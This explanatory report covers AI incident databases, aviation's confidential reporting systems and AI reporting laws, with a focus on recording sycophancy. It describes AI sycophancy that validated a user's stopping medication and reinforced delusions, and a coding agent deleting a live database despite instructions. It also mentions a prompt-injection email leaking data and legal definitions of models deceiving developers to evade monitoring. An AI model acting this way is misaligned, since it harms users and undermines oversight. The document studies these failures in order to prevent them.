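# Public databases of AI failures: precedents, design, and what they could show about sycophancy

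## What a public record of AI failures is, and what sycophancy is

A public AI incident database collects accounts of AI systems that harmed someone or nearly did. Editors or software turn the accounts into comparable records that anyone can search. Similar collections have existed for decades in aviation and road safety, and the people who built the AI databases modeled theirs on them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three AI databases and counted 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The incidents range from wrongful arrests after a false face match to a chatbot that told a student to die.

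Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. It is hard to record in a public database of failures because the people it harms often see no reason to complain.

### From report to record

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published an article about a woman who had let an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, transcribe her first visit to a urologist. The scribe's notes included a made-up claim that she took illegal drugs. In September the AI Incident Database added the article as report 7975 and opened Incident 1695 for the event. The incident's title gives the type of system and the error, and qualifies both with "reportedly".

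The ABC article is a report, one account of an event. A user's complaint or a company's disclosure would also be a report. The scribe's error is the incident, an event in which someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm. The word "alleges" matters because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, incident databases hold allegations as well as established facts. The record is the database's edited entry.

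Here one report produced one record, but better-known failures attract many more reports. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists 34 reports under a single record for Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly showed bias in ranking candidates after training on ten years of résumés, most of them apparently from men. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that helped with the database in its early stages, argued that grouping reports this way gives several viewpoints on an event that is often technically or socially complex. Grouping also prevents a widely covered failure from being counted once for each report. In March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident.

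Suppose the urologist had spotted the false line and deleted it before it reached the patient's file. That would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In aviation, according to an example from the AI Incident Database, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and the same fire is an "accident" if it burns someone. AI databases instead use "incident" for events that cause harm, and they differ on whether the word also covers near misses.

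Or suppose that a tester played one recording to the scribe ten times and it invented drug use in four of the transcripts. No patient has been harmed, but the product has a flaw, meaning a repeatable fault in a model or product. A database can record a flaw whether or not it has harmed anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to two events from the summer of 2025. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, which the paper codes as realised harm. Researchers also showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak data. The paper codes this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The distinction is useful for sycophancy because a tester can provoke a flattering answer without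 waiting for one to harm someone.

A hospital can't judge from a single record whether the scribe's error was a one-off, but it may be able to from many. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. One group, with 19 records, covers failures in legal, journalistic and other formal documents. Many of these failures were invented quotations or citations, including some in court filings, a South African government white paper and a KPMG report. Alongside these, the scribe's error looks like a familiar fault in a new setting, with software adding plausible but invented material to an official document, and a hospital could reasonably ask its supplier about it.

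The same batch contains a large cluster from Kosovo. Atherton, the database's lead editor, explains that he had looked closely at local election coverage there and then worked backwards through older stories. A group of records can therefore show that a kind of failure exists and recurs, but not how common it is.

### The main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors group reports, mostly from the press, into incidents, and its newest record in late September 2026 was number 1697. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which finds events automatically in news coverage and showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Independent researchers run the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository.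 Allmendinger and colleagues merged it with the AIID in September 2026 and counted 2,872 distinct incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AIID instead of collecting its own. It uses language models to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

These sizes are not comparable. AIM is more than ten times as large as the AIID partly because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 5,312 hazards among AIM's 14,530 entries in the spring of 2026. After Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM for events in which harm had occurred and merged those already in the other two databases, 6,129 were left.

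### Learning, warning and accountability

People build these databases for three purposes, and each purpose calls for a somewhat different database.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) exists mainly to help people learn from past failures. According to its *About* page, it aims to help researchers and developers "mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes". Partnership on AI imagined a product manager who finds past failures of a similar system and writes requirements to prevent a repeat. Someone who wants to learn from the scribe's error needs the audio, the exact version of the software, and what the urologist saw on the screen before the note went into the file. The clinic's name adds little. People can learn nearly as much from a near miss as from a harm, and a record is still useful if it appears six months late.

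A warning that takes six months is useless. Other clinics with the same scribe need to know this week, and they would accept some false alarms to find out that soon. AIM comes closest to serving this purpose. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets the goal of tracking events "in real time" as evidence for policy, using a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. A search that broad picks up some odd entries. In November 2026, AIM listed as a hazard a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country might lose 800,000 jobs to automation over 15 years. A policymaker watching for trouble may want that entry, but it contains no failure for an engineer to study.

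Holding a company accountable for an AI failure requires a record that names the company and evidence that will withstand its objections. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the AIAAIC Repository's goal as improving transparency and accountability. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They found that half the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed, and that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The comparison was possible only because the records or their sources identified who built or deployed the system.

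A database can serve more than one purpose, but its designers have to decide which takes priority when they conflict. If the editor names the clinic in the record, patients can hold it to account, but other clinics may not report their own near misses. If the editor waits for the vendor's reply, the record is fairer to the vendor, but the warning comes late.

### Two forms of sycophancy

The simpler form of sycophancy is agreement with a false statement. For example, a user writes that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption and asks whether that is right. The model agrees, although it would have mentioned ash and gas if the user had asked what the hazards were. The lava claim is one of 266 misconceptions in a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes. The brief also cites research in which models endorsed wrong mathematical statements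 after the user had primed them to.

In the other form, the model approves of a bad plan or a distorted self-image. When one ChatGPT user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, as quoted by Georgetown Law, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Other users reported that ChatGPT had praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" or insisted that the user was a divine messenger. These responses can't be checked in an encyclopedia, as the claim about lava can, so judging whether the model was too generous requires some view of what a candid adviser would have said.

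Training on human approval can produce both forms without anyone intending it. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, for instance by having them choose the better of two or press a thumbs-up button. They then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. When people prefer a pleasant wrong answer to an unwelcome correct one, the training rewards the pleasant answer. According to Georgetown Law's summary, the Anthropic study found that preference models often favoured well-written sycophantic answers that affirmed a common misconception over more accurate ones that might contradict the user.

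The best-known example of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and rolled back four days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead partly because the users who tried the update liked it. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI published only high-level summaries of its fixes and did not arrange independent verification, so its account of the cause rests largely on its own word.

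### Why flattery rarely becomes a report

In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway. Anyone who saw the car knew that something had gone wrong. A person whose chatbot has just praised a poor business plan finds the service quick, friendly and useful, and may well press the thumbs-up button. If the business fails a year later, they will probably blame the market or themselves. Approval like this helped train the model to give undeserved praise, and users who approve of the praise don't complain about it.

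This is a serious problem for a database that depends on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* warns readers to treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The press tends to cover sycophancy when someone dies, nearly dies or sues. One of the 11 records that Atherton grouped under chatbots and personal harm in the summer of 2026 concerns a Californian man who attempted suicide after GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions. The record dates the event to 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and entered the database more than a year after the event.

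Often someone other than the user notices the problem. In another record in Atherton's group, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a Pittsburgh man's stalking and threats against women, who had good reason to object when he did not. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page lists a case from Lebanon in which the parents of a 15-year-old boy who died allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. When the harm is private and moderate, such as a wasted year or a medical worry put off too long, there may be no one else to notice it.

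A public record can also come too late. The April 2025 update was in use for only a few days, so a database that took a month to publish would not have warned anyone in time, though it could still have helped developers afterwards. The update's sycophancy was also crude, and Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that more skilful sycophancy will be harder to detect. Users can post a screenshot of a chatbot applauding an absurd business idea, but they have nothing to show when it is slightly too encouraging about a plausible one.

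## How aviation collects reports of its own failures

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while preparing to land at Dulles airport, near Washington. The crash killed all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The controller had cleared the flight for its approach at 7,000 feet and expected the crew to keep to the heights on their chart, but the crew thought they could descend to 1,800 feet straight away. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, placed the crash 25 nautical miles from the airport in its report *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975). The board traced part of the misunderstanding to the controllers' handbook, which had unclear procedures and left key terms undefined.

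Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night. They narrowly missed the mountaintop and realised what they had done only after landing. They reported the mistake to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots. TWA's pilots never got the warning because airlines had no system for sharing such information. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, describes this as a reason for founding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976.

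### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first tried to collect the reports itself. In the spring of 1975 it invited pilots and others to report safety problems and offered them a limited waiver of punishment. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could discipline them. Reynard directed ASRS, so he is not a neutral source, but the FAA evidently agreed, because it asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports instead.

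The FAA pays for the system and offers the legal protection, while NASA holds the reports. The current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021), commit the FAA not to seek any report filed with NASA and NASA not to release one that could identify the people involved, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has managed it.

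According to Billings, one of its founders at NASA, ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. The FAA and others replied to 108 of them, and action was under way on 70.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. Under "transactional immunity", the reporter escapes a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. He thinks a reporting system needs use immunity but could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity. In 1979 the FAA wrote use immunity into its regulations and narrowed the waiver of penalties. Reynard believes that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme, because the FAA also needed to enforce its rules.

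### One report, step by step

In October 2025 a hobbyist drone pilot wanted to film a city from the roof balcony of an apartment building. The app the pilot normally used to check for restricted airspace no longer worked, and its link to the FAA's website led to an error page. The pilot checked an aviation chart instead, but it did not mark a restricted area across the water, and the drone flew over that area and a neighbouring prison. Later that day three police officers came to the balcony but issued no citation. The pilot's account appears in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 records about drones.

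A report takes about half an hour to complete, online or on paper, and NASA has separate forms for drone operators, pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Most reports come through airlines that run their own reporting programmes and forward what they receive to NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines and 240 submitted on paper.

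Since the police already knew about the drone flight, the FAA could have learned of it from them and found that the pilot had broken the rules. But it would not have imposed a fine or suspended the pilot's certificate if the pilot met four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
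- The pilot could prove that they had sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

The report form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. The pilot can then use the strip to prove to the FAA that they reported in time, but the FAA can't get a list from NASA of people who have reported their own mistakes.

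Before the strip goes back, two analysts read the report, normally within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They are experienced aviation workers, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They first look for crimes and accidents, and NASA refers those reports to the authorities with the names still attached. They also look for urgent hazards, which can justify an alert before they finish the rest of the work. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record.

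Some reports are then analyzed in detail. An analyst may call the reporter to clear up a point, as happened with the drone pilot. The call has to come early because NASA will soon have no way to contact the reporter. Analysts remove names, companies and anything else that might identify someone. In the drone record, the airport is replaced with "ZZZ", the date is reduced to a month, and the time is given as a six-hour window.

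The analysts also code the report by assigning it standard categories, so that others can find and compare it. They coded the drone flight as an airspace violation that someone else detected, with the chart, procedures and human factors as contributing causes. They coded the primary problem as "ambiguous", which is sensible, since the pilot missed the restriction partly because an app had disappeared. After a final check of the coding, the record enters the public database with the pilot's narrative and a short synopsis, and NASA destroys the original report.

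Destroying the original protects the reporter but makes the report harder to check. NASA tells users of the data that it does not investigate reporters' claims beyond any follow-up contact with them, and that little can be verified after de-identification. If the drone pilot misremembered the chart, later researchers could not learn that from ASRS.

NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix the hazard, such as an airport or the FAA, but has no authority to order a repair. In 2023 it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

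Reporters also get a reply. Reynard describes a package containing the stamped strip, a thank-you letter, blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, a monthly newsletter with excerpts from other people's reports. He thought contributors would stop reporting if they saw no results. People who report a chatbot's errors to a public database have even less reason to continue without a reply, since the database can't protect them from a fine.

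### What the counts can show

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million by April 2026. The AI Incident Database's entire collection in March 2026 equals about two weeks of ASRS reports. NASA spends roughly $3 million a year on processing, nearly all of it on labour, or about $24 for each report it expects to receive.

NASA warns that even this many reports can't be used to work out how common a problem is. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, which might be over half of all such events or a small fraction. Near collisions may seem to cluster in one area because pilots there know about ASRS and are more willing to report. Traffic also affects the totals. Intake fell by about 40%, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the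 drop doesn't show that flying became safer.

NASA keeps basic categories for every report, but the public database includes narratives only from reports that NASA's analysts choose, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes that choice as subjective. Counts of public records therefore depend on both what people chose to report and what analysts chose to publish.

NASA claims that its report counts are minimums. If it receives 881 reports of aircraft leaving their assigned track in a year, it argues, at least 881 such events took place. This is true only if the reporters are right about what they saw and the analysts have merged duplicate reports. In the drone set, one pilot described a near collision with what may have been a kite, and another reported hitting either a drone or a bird. An AI database would have the same problem with complaints of sycophancy, because a user may call a chatbot's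 answer flattery when the praise was fair.

NASA considers the narratives the most valuable part of ASRS, and the drone pilot's account shows why. The FAA can't estimate from one report how often drones enter restricted areas, but it can learn how a pilot who tried to check the rules still broke them. It could decide that a dead link is worth fixing without knowing how often such violations happen.

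### What investigators and flight recorders add

ASRS does not have to explain crashes because the NTSB investigates them. US rules require aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB can then examine the wreckage, the recordings and the procedures the people involved were following. Its investigators established that Flight 514's crew received warnings seven seconds and one second before impact, which was apparently too late. A pilot's voluntary report could hardly have supplied this information. The NTSB also recommended changes that addressed more than the crew's mistake, such as requiring controllers to issue safety advisories.

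The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to adopt its recommendations. Its independence matters because the FAA's own handbook was among the things at fault. US law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which leaves investigators freer to look for causes without settling who should pay. This rule applies even after people have died, when voluntary reports are no longer protected.

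Accident investigations have limits, as Reynard points out. Accidents are rare, the pilots are often dead, and survivors may hide mistakes that could cost them a great deal in court. Investigators often learn what happened but not why someone made a particular choice. Investigations also take time. The NTSB adopted its report on Flight 514 almost a year after the crash. Worldwide, investigators had released final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study covered by Airways.

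Airlines also collect flight data automatically. Equipment on the aircraft records height, speed and other measurements, and software flags flights that go outside set limits. This catches mistakes that a crew did not notice or did not want to report, but the data don't show what the crew thought they were doing. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many airlines encourage pilots to add a written account when the software flags a flight.

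The United and TWA flights show what each method can contribute. Flight data could have shown that the United aircraft was too low, even if its crew had never realised. The crew could explain that they had misunderstood the clearance. After the TWA crash, the NTSB could also examine the controllers' role and find the fault in the handbook. None of these methods would have helped TWA's pilots without a way to warn other airlines.

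An AI company could monitor its models in a similar way, using software to flag conversations in a sample where the model praises a dangerous plan. This is promising for sycophancy because the company would not have to wait for a user to complain. But setting the limit is harder than in aviation. An airline can specify how low an aircraft may fly at each point of an approach, while people disagree about how much encouragement is too much. The company would also hold the data and set the limit itself, so outsiders would need a way to check its results.

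### Comparing reporting systems across industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine US industries for lessons about AI: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares reporting systems on seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to ASRS, the NTSB's accident system and the AI Incident Database.

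| Dimension | ASRS | NTSB accident system | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone, but mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Aircraft operators, to the NTSB | Anyone, to a non-profit's editors |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Accidents and some serious incidents | Mostly alleged harm |
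| Obligation to report | Voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, then erased | Known to the NTSB | Usually open, since most reports are press articles |
| What happens next | Alerts, newsletter, public records | Investigation, public report, recommendations | Public records |

ASRS and the AI Incident Database share a goal and are both voluntary, but ASRS reports come mostly from people who took part in an event that ended safely, while the AI Incident Database relies mostly on journalists' accounts of events that ended badly. A journalist can rarely describe what an engineer was thinking, and the engineer has no protected way to add that information.

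Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need two systems, one for confidential reports from industry and another that lets citizens prompt a regulator to investigate. Aviation already has more than two, since the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees.

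Running several systems also brings in more information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplied most of the reports. Air traffic employees supplied 7% and added details to another 7% that others had already reported. AI incidents may need at least as many channels, since the user, the business that deployed a product and the company that trained the model each see a different part of a failure.

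Wei and Heim are less hopeful about independent AI databases, which they argue often lack the information needed for learning because companies and governments have not committed to them. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems beyond such databases. The comparison is useful evidence of what established industries do, but it can't show which design prevents the most harm, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust reporting and so excluded any in which reporting had failed. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to changes such as the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, but it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

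### How far the analogy holds

ASRS relies on people who can tell that something has gone wrong. Airline and air taxi pilots, who filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, know what altitude the controller assigned and can read their actual altitude from an instrument. Some AI users are in a similar position. The urologist who deletes an invented claim about drug use knows what the patient said, and would make a good reporter. Someone whose chatbot has overpraised a business plan has nothing comparable to check the praise against, and may have asked for advice because they couldn't see the plan's weaknesses themselves.

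In reporting sycophancy, a company's expert testers may resemble pilots more than its users do. A confidential outside system could have collected some OpenAI testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, along with doubts from testers at other companies. One tester's unease would be weak evidence, but Reynard says ASRS staff could not tell which reports were trivial, because some that looked trivial alone pointed to a real problem when combined with others.

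Aviation also has good counts of how much people fly. The GAJSC, a joint safety group of government and industry, estimated 0.47 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, for the fiscal year up to mid-January 2026. ASRS reports alone can't produce such a rate, but researchers can at least compare them with the number of flights. AI companies know how many conversations people have with their models, but public databases generally lack these figures. Even with them, a researcher would have to decide what to count. One conversation is a reasonable unit for an invented quotation, but may be too small a unit for a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over months.

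Pilots and passengers share a strong interest in avoiding crashes because they are on the same aircraft. Airlines also have reasons to cooperate, since one crash can frighten passengers away from all of them, and NASA says that most airline reporting programmes support sharing data with ASRS. But NASA also warns that companies may suppress information that would embarrass them or help a competitor. Sycophancy makes the conflict between safety and commercial interests worse because customers may enjoy being flattered. A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to one that doesn't, even if its own users would be better off.

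The FAA can also encourage pilots to report because it can waive a penalty they fear, the suspension of their certificate. Ordinary chatbot users face no such penalty, so a waiver would give them no reason to report. AI companies have more to lose, but much of their worry is about lawsuits, and a regulator can't simply waive a private person's right to sue.

The FAA's policy for companies may be a better model for AI developers than its separate policy for pilots. The FAA forgoes civil penalties against companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. An AI regulator could make a similar offer only where clear rules exist, and sycophancy may not violate any. Several agencies might also have to agree to the offer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of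 the risks that AI incident reports uncover. That would avoid the need for a new agency, but a company that disclosed a violation to one regulator would want to know whether the others would also waive penalties.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies report serious incidents to national regulators. This is reasonable for serious harm, and aviation also makes accident reports mandatory. But the experience of 1975 suggests that these regulators would struggle to collect candid voluntary reports of near misses, because the people who know the most would be confessing to an agency that could punish them. A separate body could collect those reports without shielding companies from responsibility when someone dies. ASRS has never protected people who report accidents, and it still receives thousands of reports of near misses a month.

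## Deciding what counts as a reportable failure

A man spends months telling a chatbot that strangers are watching him. The chatbot agrees every time, and he eventually kills himself. A woman tells the same chatbot that she wants to stop taking her medication, and it congratulates her. She stops, falls seriously ill, and recovers after her sister takes her to a doctor. Meanwhile, an update makes the chatbot slightly too encouraging towards several million people, none of whom can name any harm it has done them.

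These cases are invented, although the first two resemble real allegations. Someone building a database has to decide which of them to include, but Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Databases and reporting laws differ on whether the man's and the woman's cases would count, but nearly all of them would leave out the millions of people who received slightly too much praise.

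### What the public databases accept

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Before creating a record, an editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID) checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence.

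To judge the system's causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Nobody could answer this confidently about the man's death. But the database accepts allegations, so a lawsuit describing the conversations and the family's claims would normally be enough to include the case.

Editors count a false or offensive chatbot answer as an incident only if they also find something more, such as a user who relied on the answer or suffered psychological injury. The woman relied on the chatbot's encouragement and fell ill, so her case qualifies if a public source describes it.

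Suppose instead that her sister had stepped in before she missed a dose. The AIID would count this as near harm, because someone outside the system stopped events that could easily have hurt her. If the chatbot had corrected itself and told her to see her doctor, the case would usually not qualify, because a built-in safeguard would have prevented the harm. This rule keeps routine corrections out of the database, but leaves out evidence a developer would want, such as how often the chatbot needed to correct itself.

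The other two definitions appear in a comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened, and the OECD's monitor lists hazards separately.

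The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that has become public. The event must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that caused or could have caused harm. This definition suits a car crash better than a conversation, because the chatbot's agreement built up over months, even though the man's death was sudden.

### What companies must report by law

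Reporting laws are narrower than the databases, because a company that breaks them may face a penalty. The European Union's AI Act puts its main reporting duty in Article 73, which applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and some systems built into regulated products. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must report a "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

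- A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
- Someone breaches EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The provider reports to the authority that supervises products on the market in the country where the incident happened. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

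A general-purpose chatbot used for personal conversation is unlikely to be a high-risk system. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (a category meant for the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The companies behind the leading chatbots are therefore more likely to have to report the man's death under Article 55 than under Article 73.

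California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
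- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. The law limits "catastrophic" to risks such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so one death after a long conversation would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the New York act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

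| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish reports | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | No duty to publish reports | Applies since August 2025 |
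| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate authority | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | Annual reports by the state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

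The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, complicates the status of Article 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

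These dates apply to the chapter of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets requirements for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so technically it may already apply. But a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until the classification rules take effect. Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

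The Omnibus also moved some reports to the AI Office. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report there, and the AI Office must pass the relevant information to a national authority. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on violations and name the companies, so the public could learn about a fine without seeing the incident report.

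Companies also lack settled guidance on what to report. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September but still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Omnibus. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* says the draft's examples suggest that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. A broad duty could help cover sycophancy, since a chatbot's contribution to harm is nearly always indirect.

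### What the US government is building

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents, but in October 2026 the White House began to demand reports. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so.

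The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. They use the term "super intelligence control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into it, because the attacker is then the main cause.

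The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they offer channels for sharing information about both. Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. These measures are a step towards learning from near misses, but they do little to address sycophancy. A chatbot that praises a woman's plan to stop her medication has not escaped anyone's control.

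Three bills in the House of Representatives would go further. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, says the bill gives developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as aimed at catastrophic risk, so it would probably not cover any of the three cases of sycophancy. The bill as introduced in July would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California and New York.

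That may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, is reworking it to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would give designated developers seven days to report dangerous model behaviour and security failures to the Secretary of Commerce. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says the department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* says the bill would protect the reports from public disclosure, and that a developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million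 per violation.

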